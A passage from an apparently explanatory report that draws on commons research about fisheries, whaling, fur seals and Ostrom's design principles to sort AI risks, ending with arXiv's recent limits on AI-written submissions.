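The total number of traps in the state then rose. A limit of 800 forces a lobsterman with 1,500 traps to cut back, but it allows one with 300 to add 500. Newcomers also arrived, many of them from failing fisheries elsewhere. Lobstermen had long warned that limiting each member's traps would do little without limiting entry, as on the invented pasture. In 1999 the legislature let zones restrict entry, for instance by admitting one new licence holder for every two who left. It also restricted how many traps people with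 small operations could add.

Restricting entry made the boundaries matter much more. Officials had drawn the zones along the informal territories and expected little trouble. But some boundaries allegedly cut across grounds that fishermen from several harbours had used, and limiting a zone's membership would do little if neighbours could still fish there freely. A new rule barred people from putting more than 49% of their traps in another zone. All seven zones were soon in boundary disputes. Acheson and colleagues still judge the law a success, though they say that fishermen who want conservation are often most interested in conserving the lobsters for themselves.

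The catch held at around 20 million pounds a year for decades after 1947 and had passed 47 million by the late 1990s. Many local observers gave part of the credit to the rules, which protect both small and very large lobsters, but Acheson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody agreed on the cause. *American Lobster Benchmark Stock Assessment Finds GOM/GBK Stock Not Depleted* (2025), from ASMFC, the commission through which the Atlantic states manage shared fish, estimates that lobster numbers in the Gulf of Maine and on neighbouring Georges Bank have fallen 34% since their 2018 peak. At about 202 million lobsters, the stock is not depleted, but boats are catching slightly more than the commission's overfishing threshold. Maine DMR's *Statement from DMR Commissioner on ASMFC American Lobster Benchmark Stock Assessment* notes that the overfishing finding did not prompt immediate action.

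Temperature probably explains part of both the boom and the decline. In warmer southern New England, the stock is down to 6 million lobsters, a third of the threshold below which it counts as depleted, even though overfishing is not occurring there now. The assessment's reviewers warned against blaming the environment so much that managers ignore fishing. The rules may have helped Maine's lobstermen through good years, but it is too early to know whether they can cut fishing enough when the stock declines.

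### Quotas and the race to fish

Farther offshore, boats from many ports use the same grounds and no harbour can hold a territory, so the state has to limit who fishes there. Since the late 1970s, most coastal states have claimed control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles out, which lets them turn foreign boats away and license their own.

Licences and a total limit on the catch can protect the fish while still wasting most of the income. If officials close the season once the fleet reaches the limit, each owner wants to catch as much as possible before the others do. Owners buy faster boats and more gear, the fleet reaches the limit sooner, and officials shorten the next season.

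From 1995 to 2000, the main season in the US West Coast fishery for sablefish, a deep-water species, lasted only five to ten days. A crew that waited out a one-day storm in a five-day season lost a fifth of its fishing time for the year, so crews went out in bad weather, overloaded their boats, skipped sleep and put off repairs. Fishing in the United States kills workers at about 30 times the average rate for all jobs, and severe weather contributed to about four in five fatal accidents on West Coast fishing vessels between 2000 and 2009.

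Managers understood the problem but could not fix it for several years, because Congress had imposed a moratorium on new individual quota programmes in 1996. In 1997 they gave sablefish boats equal catch limits, but had to make the season too short for the fleet to reach them. Limits that the fleet had time to reach would have counted as individual quotas.

An individual quota gives each holder a fixed share of the total allowable catch, which scientists and officials set for the season. It resembles a stint, except that the amount changes with the condition of the stock. Under an individual transferable quota, or ITQ, the holder can also sell the share. A crew with a quota can stay in port during a storm, because nobody else is entitled to catch its share.

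Sablefish crews got a working quota system in 2001. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, found that the average yearly rate at which boats set out on high-wind days fell by 79%. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) reports that the rate of safety incidents the Coast Guard reported in the fishery fell by 87%. The 87% figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, so better equipment and training may account for some of the drop.

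Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022), in *A Safer Catch?*, extended the test to eight US fisheries, using similar fisheries that had not changed their management as a comparison where they could. The results were less uniform than the sablefish numbers suggest. Three of the fisheries show why:

| Fishery | Season before quotas | Season after quotas | Trips in high wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 5–10 days | 2.5 months, later 7 | fell |
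| Bering Sea snow and tanner crab | 6–31 days | 229 days | fell |
| Bristol Bay king crab | 4–6 days | 93 days | no significant change |

King crab crews still hurried because they wanted to finish before the snow crab fishing began. High-wind trips also fell in the Atlantic scallop and Gulf of Mexico reef fish fisheries, did not change significantly for Pacific whiting, and rose for West Coast groundfish. The groundfish fleet had never raced, because limits covering two months at a time had spread its fishing through the year, and it packed its work into fewer days once it had quotas. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that freedom to choose when to fish makes crews safer, and quotas provide that freedom only where the old rules had taken it away.

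*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) provides the best-known evidence on the fish. It uses catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 commercial fisheries, 121 of which had adopted ITQs. It counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries met that definition, and the share was about half as high among ITQ fisheries as among the others.

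Individual transferable quotas (ITQs) were concentrated in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, where the fisheries might have done well anyway. To account for this, Costello, Gaines and Lynham matched ITQ fisheries with others in the same ecosystem, genus or species, and also compared fisheries with their own past. In the matched comparisons, the share of collapsed fisheries was about seven percentage points lower under ITQs. Each further year under ITQs lowered the share by roughly another half a point, about enough to offset its rise in other fisheries. The researchers estimate that if every fishery had switched to ITQs in 1970, only 9% would have been collapsed by 2003.

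That last figure rests on only 121 fisheries, about 1% of the sample. Catch is also only a rough guide to how many fish are left, though no worldwide record of fish stocks existed. The hardest problem is that an ITQ is a share of a total limit, so a country that adopts ITQs usually starts setting and enforcing a scientific limit too. Matching fisheries by species cannot show which of the two protected the stocks. Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, acknowledge that later studies both reinforced and challenged their finding. For example, Timothy Essington's 2010 comparison of North American fisheries found that such programmes made fisheries steadier from year to year without systematically increasing the amount of fish. The case that quotas end racing is therefore stronger than the case that they rebuild stocks, which can still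 be exhausted if the total limit is too high.

### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), from Canada's fisheries department (DFO), puts the peak catch at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers were taking most of the fish. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the amount of cod available to catch fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977.

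In 1977 Canada extended its jurisdiction to 200 miles offshore and forced most of the foreign fleets out. Foreign boats kept fishing the Nose and Tail of the Grand Banks, two parts of the fishing grounds that lay beyond the limit. But Canada now controlled most of the stock, and by the argument so far, the stock should have begun to recover.

Expelling foreign trawlers helped for a while, and the stock grew through the early 1980s. Rebecca Schijns, who modelled the fishery's history, told Hakai Magazine (*Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*) that strict management at that stage could have restored it within a few years. Her model estimates a lasting yield of around 200,000 tonnes a year under a cautious approach. Instead, Canada subsidised a large fleet of its own to replace the foreign one.

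Canada did set annual quotas, which officials believed were a moderate fraction of the stock, but they had overestimated the stock. They relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high because cod bunch together as they become scarce and skippers with good equipment can still find them. Offshore cod crews therefore never saw the shrinking catches that would warn a fleet in Gordon's model.

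By 1989 government scientists had realised the mistake and recommended cutting quotas by half. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* says the federal government ignored them. A cut of that size would have closed fish plants in towns with little other work, and ministers would have taken the blame immediately, while the harm from waiting was still uncertain. By 1992 the weight of breeding cod had fallen to 1% of its estimated peak. That July the government stopped nearly all fishing for northern cod, which put tens of thousands of people out of work.

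Some people blamed the cod collapse on nature, pointing to the extreme cold of the late 1980s and early 1990s and the 1991 collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. One version of this argument was that too few young cod had survived to replace the older ones. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested this version on six Canadian cod stocks and found no difference between the relevant generations and earlier ones. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%.

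In DFO's current model, natural mortality among cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which only about 8% of fish survive a year. Before the collapse it was below 0.4, a rate at which at least two-thirds survive. These estimates can be too high if crews dumped fish without reporting them, because those fish can look like natural deaths, although the model is designed to correct for incomplete reporting. Cold water and hunger very likely made the collapse worse. But for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did, so the stock could withstand few additional deaths when conditions worsened.

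Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024. DFO estimates the breeding stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, 2.3 times the level below which it considers a stock critical, with a 70% probability that the stock is in what it calls the Healthy Zone. Its scientists caution that they have lowered these benchmarks as the fish have changed, so the stock's status has improved more between assessments than the amount of fish alone would justify.

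DFO's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* allows a commercial catch of 59,000 tonnes, about 7% of the 1968 peak. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, expects total removals to rise by about 55% from 2025 and wanted more caution. A 55% increase over the removals DFO authorised for 2025–26 would be about 66,000 tonnes. For a catch slightly smaller than that, DFO projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now, and a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical range. So the risk of another collapse within three years looks low, and ministers again have to decide how much of the recovery to give up for larger catches.

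Like the agencies that ran the American range, Canada had closed the gate and still had to get the number right.

### Whaling on the high seas

No country could keep others from hunting Antarctic whales. In 1946 the main whaling countries signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission. The commission set a yearly Antarctic limit, at first 16,000 "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. It did not divide the limit among countries, so their fleets raced for it, as the sablefish boats did later. Because the limit covered all these species together, a fleet supported by plentiful fin whales also had good reason to kill any rare blue whale it met.

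A government could exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within 90 days. The commission had no inspectors of its own. Each country put its own nationals aboard its factory ships as inspectors and reported its own catches.

The Soviet Union used this to hide much of its whaling. Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin, made the fraud public in 1993, and scientists who had sailed with the fleets supplied records they had secretly kept. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later used the surviving records to estimate that Soviet fleets had left roughly 180,000 whales unreported, about a third of the total Soviet catch. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported taking 2,710 humpbacks but took more than 48,000, about 25,000 of them in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961. The whaling stations on Australia's east coast ran out of humpbacks and closed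 in 1962, and their operators did not know why the whales had disappeared so quickly.

Profit doesn't explain Soviet whaling very well. Planners set targets for the weight and number of whales, crews earned bonuses for exceeding them, and each good year led to a higher target. Unlike Hardin's herder, who wants the money from the extra animal, the whalers were filling a quota that had little to do with what anyone needed, so falling income did not slow them down as it would have in Gordon's fishery.

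False reports also damaged the commission's science, because its members used the catches that governments declared to help estimate how many whales remained. Countries did not agree to exchange observers until 1972, when few large whales were left in the Antarctic. The commission's ban on commercial whaling came in the mid-1980s.

### The fur seal treaty

Four governments had done much better with northern fur seals, another animal of the open sea. The seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific, mainly the American Pribilofs and the Russian Commander Islands. Sealers on land could kill young males and spare the females, which did little harm to the herd because one male mates with many females. But the seals spend much of the year at sea, where Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them from boats. Those crews could not easily tell the sexes apart, so they killed many nursing mothers,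 whose pups starved on the islands. Many of the seals they shot also sank before anyone could recover them.

The United States tried to protect its herd by seizing Canadian ships in the Bering Sea. In 1893 an international tribunal ruled that it had no right to do this beyond the usual three-mile limit. The United States could still keep others off the islands, but it couldn't stop them from hunting the seals in open water. The herd had probably numbered over two million when the United States bought Alaska. By 1911 it was down to a few hundred thousand.

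That year the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention. They banned hunting at sea, with an exception for Indigenous hunters using traditional boats. In return, the countries with breeding islands shared the skins they took on land. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan, which had a small breeding colony on Robben Island, gave 10% to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each as an advance.

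These side payments gave Canada and Japan a reason to keep the agreement. Without them, both countries would only have lost by giving up sealing at sea, however much the herd grew. Because they received a fixed percentage of the harvest, they earned more as the herd recovered, without sending out ships. Either could still have withdrawn, but it would have lost its share and gone back to competing for seals at sea.

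Sealers from a fifth country, or Canadians sailing under a fifth country's flag, could still have ruined the agreement. The four governments could not stop them from killing seals in mid-ocean, so they closed their ports to ships that hunted seals at sea and banned imports of fur seal skins that lacked official marks and certificates. London dressed and sold most of the world's sealskins, so with Britain in the treaty, outsiders would have had trouble finding buyers and little reason to make the trip.

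The herd grew to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan left the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating too many fish, and the four countries made a new agreement in 1957 that lasted until 1984. Conditions were unusually favourable for cooperation because only four governments had to agree, the seals returned each year to islands where people could count them, and one city dominated the trade. Whales, by contrast, breed at sea, and in the 1950s more countries hunted them and sold the oil and meat in several markets.

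### Ports and markets

A ship on the high seas is mainly under the authority of the country whose flag it flies. Some owners therefore register their boats in countries that barely check them, and other governments usually have no right to board. But a fishing ship generally has to enter some country's territory to refuel, repair its gear and sell its catch.

The Port State Measures Agreement, which members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted in 2009 and which took effect in 2016, requires foreign fishing vessels to ask permission before entering port. If the port's government has good evidence that a vessel fished illegally, it must refuse to let the vessel land fish or refuel, and must tell other governments what it found. It doesn't need the cooperation of the vessel's flag state, because it is only deciding who may use its own harbour.

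Market controls apply to buyers, so they can put pressure on a country's fleet without patrol boats having to catch anyone. Since 2000, the countries that manage Antarctic fishing have required documents that track each load of toothfish, a valuable deep-sea species, from the boat to the importer. The European Union has required a certificate for most imported sea fish since 2010, and it can ban imports from a country that doesn't control its fleet. It formally warned Thailand in 2015 and lifted the warning in 2019, after Thailand had rewritten its fishing law.

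Both kinds of control can be evaded. Crews can transfer fish between ships at sea and mix illegal catch with legal catch, and a single lax port can attract the boats that others turn away. The controls also do little to stop a country that cheats on its own behalf. Soviet whalers flew the Soviet flag, returned to Soviet ports and delivered most of their catch to the Soviet state, so no foreign harbour master or customs officer would have seen the whales.

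## Five questions for sorting AI risks

Grazing villages, fishing harbours and whaling nations kept their resources or lost them for reasons that mostly fit under five questions.

1. Can anyone keep newcomers out, and if so, who? The lobstermen of Matinicus could, and so could the four fur seal governments once they controlled the ports and the market. In the Antarctic nobody could.
2. Can anyone observe use and trace it to the user? At Alanya the fisherman whose turn it was saw any intruder, while Soviet fleets left about 180,000 whales out of their reports.
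3. Can anyone make a violator lose something? Manor courts fined their own tenants but had little hold over people from the next manor.
4. Do the rule-makers bear the harm if the rules fail? The citizens of Törbel who limit the animals also live off the pasture. Soviet planners who set whaling targets had no such stake in the whales.
5. How many breaches can the arrangement tolerate? English commons lasted for centuries although courts kept fining people for overgrazing them, but a single sealing fleet from a fifth country could have undone the fur seal treaty.

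The five questions and the resulting sorting of AI risks are this report's own application of commons research, not a settled consensus.

The answers help show who can limit a given use of AI. Sometimes the users can limit it through community rules, which they make and enforce themselves. Sometimes the owner or host of a service can limit it through provider rules, which it enforces by refusing service. Where neither can exclude people or penalize them, the remaining option is external enforcement, meaning limits that a state, a treaty body or another outside authority imposes.

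### Ostrom's eight principles

Most of the questions have a counterpart in Ostrom's work on why some shared resources last. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), her Nobel lecture, describes how colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies, in which Ostrom hoped to find the particular rules that went with success. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about who could take what, and the ones that went with success varied from place to place. The long-lived systems shared more general features. Ostrom listed eight of these in *Governing the Commons* and called them "design principles", though she later thought that "best practices" might have confused fewer readers.

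Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies. They split three of the principles into two parts each. For 77 cases, they recorded which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully, leaving a blank where the original author didn't say. They counted a case in favour of a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

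| Principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear rules on who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource itself | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Limits on use that suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to what members contribute | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
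| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Government lets the users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. In large systems, small organisations nest inside larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Of the 24 cases without clear rules on who could use the resource, 22 failed. Boundaries around the resource itself mattered less, since four of the 11 communities without them succeeded. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where there is seldom a physical area to enclose but often a list of account holders.

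Ten of the 42 communities that had monitors failed, compared with one of the 28 whose monitors were users or answered to users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in the hills of Nepal with paid guards. In one, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them, and villagers were starting to take too much from the forest.

These counts cover only communities that scholars chose to write about, and Cox and colleagues relied on each author's judgment of success. Causation can also run in reverse. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. The nesting of small organisations in larger ones, the principle that would matter most for any worldwide arrangement, has the weakest support in the table and is significant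 only at the 10% level.

Most objections to the principles were theoretical. The 91 studies averaged 3.73 on a scale from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive), while the nine with no field evidence averaged 2.33. The most common complaint was that clear boundaries are too rigid for people such as Sahelian herders, who negotiate access to one another's land as they go. Several of these critics said they were not defending open access.

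The questions about exclusion, monitoring and sanctions roughly match items on Ostrom's list. The question about who bears the harm draws on principles 2b, 3 and 4b. The list omits tolerance for breaches, probably because a pasture or a fishery can withstand a good deal of petty cheating, whereas some AI risks can't be managed with that much cheating.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Real communities differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature caused a given outcome. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) therefore gave groups of volunteers a shared resource in the laboratory and changed one condition at a time.

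In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared one, whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared investment, but game theory predicted that people choosing separately would put in a total of 64. The experiment has the same structure as the invented pasture, with 72 in place of 80 and eight users in place of ten. The group's gain is proportional to n × (72 − n), where n is the number of tokens in the shared investment, so it peaks at 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72.

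*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports the results for groups with 25 tokens per person, where the temptation to overuse was strong. The 90% figure comes from Ostrom's Nobel lecture.

| What the group could do | Share of the maximum gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Only choose, without talking | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Pay a fee to fine someone | 39% | no better than without fines |
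| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a joint plan and on their own fines | 93% | 90% |
| Have the chance to make such an agreement but not make one | 56% | – |

When the groups could not talk, they did slightly worse than if nobody had touched the shared investment. Talking helped a great deal, although promises were not binding and each person still chose in private. People broke their word 13% of the time. When the total was higher than agreed, the others complained about the unknown offender ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough to make that person keep the agreement again.

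When players could fine one another but not talk, the fines used up what they gained. Players fined one another more often than theory predicts for selfish people, and a few did so in revenge on whoever they suspected of having fined them. The Italian villages' rule worked better when Casari and Plott tested it, perhaps because the inspector kept the fine, so the money stayed in the group.

Four of the six groups designed their own system. They got the best result, and their members broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The other two groups had a defection rate of 42%, but they may have been less cooperative to begin with, so some of the gap between the two results, 93% and 56%, probably reflects differences between the participants.

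Later work supports communication more than fines. In an experiment with a somewhat different payoff structure, Cason and Gangadharan found that letting participants fine each other raised neither cooperation nor yield, and that people who could talk did not need fines (*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, 2016). *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a similar result from a study by Ostrom and others, in which participants played a computer game that involved collecting tokens from a shared field.

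The group was closed in all of these experiments, so no ninth person could enter and exploit the agreement. The results are therefore good evidence about what a small closed group can do for itself, but they are not evidence about open access.

### What a violator stands to lose

The ten members who share the pasture have agreed on four animals each and earn 160 apiece. A fifth animal would earn its owner another 35. If the others detect one breach in four, a fine has to exceed 140 to deter the owner, because the owner expects to pay only a quarter of it on average. That is most of a season's income, and a poor herder might not be able to pay it.

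Suppose the group bars anyone it catches from using the pasture for the next season instead of fining them. The offender loses 160. If the group detects one breach in four, the expected loss is 40, more than the 35 gained from a fifth animal, so adding the animal is no longer profitable. The group only has to keep out someone it already knows, and has no money to collect.

Now suppose a stranger slips one animal onto the pasture at night. With 41 animals there, each earns 39, so the stranger gains 39. The stranger has no grazing rights to lose. At the same rate of detection, a fine would have to exceed 156 to deter the stranger, and someone would have to find them and make them pay, which usually takes a court with authority where the stranger lives.

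So a good deal depends on membership being worth something, and several things can make it worth less:

- Detection can be too rare. Below about 22%, a season's exclusion no longer outweighs the gain from a fifth animal.
- The breach can be too big. A herder who puts out 22 animals instead of four gains 324. At one detection in four, it would take the loss of more than eight seasons to deter that.
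- The stint may be about to collapse anyway. If ten herders go back to choosing separately, each earns about 53, so the expected cost of exclusion drops to 13.
- The offender may be able to come back under another name. If a new name costs 10, then exclusion costs 10, and a quarter of that deters nobody.

The last of these will be familiar to anyone who has run an online service with free accounts.

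The 22-animal herder shows why penalties need to rise with the size of the offence. They should also start small. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, argues that a first penalty mainly serves to show everyone that the group notices cheating, which doesn't require treating every infraction as a major crime. Small first penalties also limit the damage when the group accuses the wrong person, which matters more as groups grow. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, model a large population in which cheating spreads distrust from one meeting to the next and people sometimes misread what others did. As such errors become more common, cooperation loses value faster than it would between two permanent partners.

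An outside authority also has to catch violators for its fines to deter them, and it is often less likely to detect them. Ostrom's Nobel lecture describes an experiment that Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran in Colombia with villagers who used local forests. In five villages, people could talk to each other before deciding how much to harvest. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit and inspected each person with a one-in-16 chance per round. The villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who had only talked. On the invented pasture, a one-in-16 chance of inspection would require a fine above 560 to stop a fifth animal, three and a half times what a member earns in a season.

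### Who sets the limit and who bears the harm

In Ostrom's (2000) account, users organise if the gain from new rules outweighs the burden of agreeing on them, changing their habits and monitoring one another for as long as the rules last. On the invented pasture, a stint is worth about 107 a season to each of the ten herders, which is enough to justify a few meetings and a sheep-counter. If strangers can fill the pasture, even one meeting is not worth holding.

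This comparison counts only the herders' own gains and losses. Suppose each animal also fouls a stream, which costs a village downstream 20. The herders still earn the most with 40 animals. They make 1,600 and the village loses 800, leaving 800 overall. With 30 animals, the herders would make 1,500 and the village would lose 600, leaving 900 overall. But the herders would earn 100 less with 30 animals, so they have no reason of their own to choose that limit, however well they govern themselves.

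Who bears the harm is a separate question from whether a group can govern itself. English juries could set grazing limits that shut out cottagers, and companies that build AI are in much the same position. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, because most of the people they protect are not its customers or shareholders. A club of companies could exclude outsiders, monitor its members and expel cheats, and still settle on too little safety.

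Rules can work even when only part of the harm falls on the people who make them. In the example, if half the village downstream belonged to the herders' families, the herders would count half the damage and settle on 35 animals. Liability law can have a similar effect, since it makes a company pay for harm to strangers.

### When one breach is too many

On the pasture, one member who grazes a fifth animal reduces the group's total of 1,600 by 1. If all ten members cheat this way, the total falls by 100, or about 6%. Enforcement there only has to limit cheating.

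Other harms happen in full the first time. Suppose that each of 100 users has a 1% chance per year of a breach, independently of the others. The chance that nobody commits one is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is 63%, compared with 5% for five users. Halving each user's catch would be an excellent result in a fishery, but halving each user's chance of a breach here still leaves a 39% chance of at least one. To bring that down to 5%, each of the 100 users would have to cut their chance of a breach from 1% to about 0.05%.

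(The users may not be independent. If they all rely on the same faulty safeguard, their breaches will tend to come together, which makes a year without any more likely and a year with several at once more likely too.)

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 using an imaginary round island, where each family owns a wedge of land and maintains the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The island floods if the sea gets over the lowest stretch of wall. Hirshleifer called such protection a weakest-link good, because everyone is only as well protected as the smallest contribution allows. Scott Barrett later applied the idea to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox is the standard example. As long as it circulated in one country it could spread again to the rest, so the eradication effort ended only after the last natural case, in Somalia in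 1977.

On Hirshleifer's island, a family that neglects its wall floods its own land, so it wants to keep the wall at least as high as its neighbours' walls. Likewise, few governments wanted smallpox. Help with money and labour can be enough to strengthen a weakest link that has this kind of incentive, but in many AI risks the incentive is missing. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers wants the breach and expects others to bear the damage, so help is useless and defenders have to rely on exclusion and penalties.

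How much the number of users matters depends on the kind of harm. For depletion, it seems to matter less than people expect. Ostrom cites studies of irrigation groups of up to 475 farmers that found no relation between a group's size and how well its system worked, and a study of forest groups in which the smallest had too few members to monitor properly. The number matters more for weakest-link harms, because every additional user adds another chance of failure. The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are few enough to be closer to the case of five users. Far more than 100 people can get a downloadable model, one whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter a copy.

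### Is anything being used up?

The history of pastures and fisheries may be the wrong guide to AI risks if nothing runs out. Grazing wears out a pasture and a fish can be caught only once, but copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, and a million people can run copies without leaving less for anyone else.

In an article on how OpenAI governs itself, Agafonow and Pérez (2026) compare the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, to shepherds overgrazing an open-access pasture. But they call the race an "additive" tragedy, "not subtractive", meaning that each developer that cuts corners adds to a shared danger rather than using up a shared resource.

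The distinction is real, but it is older than AI, and commons research already covers one version of it. Hardin noted in 1968 that pollution is the tragedy of the commons in reverse, since people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. The National Research Council volume gives the atmosphere "into which greenhouse gases are released" as a standard example of a common-pool resource, next to fish and timber. Emissions use up the air's limited capacity to take in more gas without harm. But Blomquist and colleagues list a stable climate as a public good, because one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's. Both descriptions are right, since the capacity runs down with use and the stable climate people lose once it is gone is a public good.

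Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related reply for AI, following earlier work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom on knowledge. Copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but storing it, documenting it and defending its licence take limited labour and equipment. He argues that data, computing power, models, evaluation and energy are each subtractable in some way that matters for governance. This argument works well for the resources that go into AI but less well for the harms AI causes, so it is better to name what is at stake for each risk.

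| Risk | What it uses up or endangers |
|---|---|
| AI-written papers and code contributions | The time of reviewers and of the people who maintain software |
| AI companies' crawling of websites | Server capacity, and owners' willingness to keep their sites open |
| AI agents drawing on a shared resource | The resource itself, such as a common computing budget |
| Misuse of AI models, whether hosted or downloadable | The safety of the victims |
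| Safety competition among frontier developers | The time each can spend on testing without falling behind |
| Competition between states over advanced AI | The time and trust that governments need to agree on limits |

(A hosted model is one that stays on its provider's servers and that people use through an account.)

The objection fails in the top three rows. An hour that a volunteer spends on a worthless submission is used up, just as grazed grass is. The two rows about competition are more like the sablefish season. No company directly uses up another's testing time, but when one releases early, the others are under more pressure to cut their testing short, as sablefish crews were under more pressure to go without sleep when their rivals were already at sea.

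For misuse the objection is largely right. Safety from attack is closer to Hirshleifer's sea wall than to Hardin's pasture, because users don't draw it down in small amounts. Commons research on dividing a limited catch has little to offer here, since the allowed number of attacks on hospitals is zero. Commons research on exclusion, tracing and penalties still applies, because an attacker whom nobody can keep out or identify is in the same position as the stranger with one animal. Agafonow and Pérez reject the subtractive picture but also recommend exclusion. They want governments to control access to the specialised chips as tightly as access to uranium, so that only authorised laboratories can enter the race.

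## AI-written papers and code contributions

Of the AI risks in that table, this one is closest to overgrazing on a village pasture, with volunteers' time as the shared resource. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, relies on volunteer moderators to check submissions. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, relies on maintainers to decide which changes to accept. Submissions now take far less effort to write because of AI, but moderators and maintainers still have to check them.

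### arXiv's rules

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of its newest rule, explains why the old arrangement stopped working. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well above it. The labour of writing had limited authors much as the supply of hay limited medieval herds. Villages set numerical limits after their farms began to grow more winter feed, and arXiv has now done the same.

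In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. arXiv said generative AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially ones without new research, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. Review articles and position papers had never officially qualified, but moderators had let some in at their discretion, according to The Decoder. The rule moved the work of judging them to journal and conference reviewers, most of whom are volunteers, as arXiv's moderators are.

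In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from someone who already posts there, according to Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media. Before that, an academic email address was enough.

On 14 May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains clear proof that they had not checked a language model's output. Economist Writing Every Day, an economics blog, lists examples including made-up references and leftover comments in which the model offers to revise its own summary. The ban applies to every listed author. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describing the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". A thin, dull paper with real references and no leftover comments would not meet that threshold.

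On 1 October 2026, arXiv set a limit of two submissions per person per calendar month, across all fields. Each person may also have no more than three submissions active at once, a limit that dates from 2024, according to 闻乐 (2026), who writes for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit because a moderator has already spent time on it. arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors.

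arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. From 2016 to 2024 the September figure had grown by about 10% a year, and since then it has grown by about 40% a year. The submissions of September 2026 also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or roughly one for every four or five papers.

The growth is uneven. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, while the other categories together about doubled. The blogger paulgp found that new economics papers were growing by 19% a year in 2024–2026, against 14% in the two years before. (Anyone checking such figures should know that arXiv also stores the date of each paper's last update, and that counting by this date produces a large recent surge that never happened.)

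### What one month can show

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported in November that submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap. That is 4.4% above September. The average monthly rise over the previous two years was a little under 3%, which would have put October at about 41,500, so growth does not appear to have slowed.

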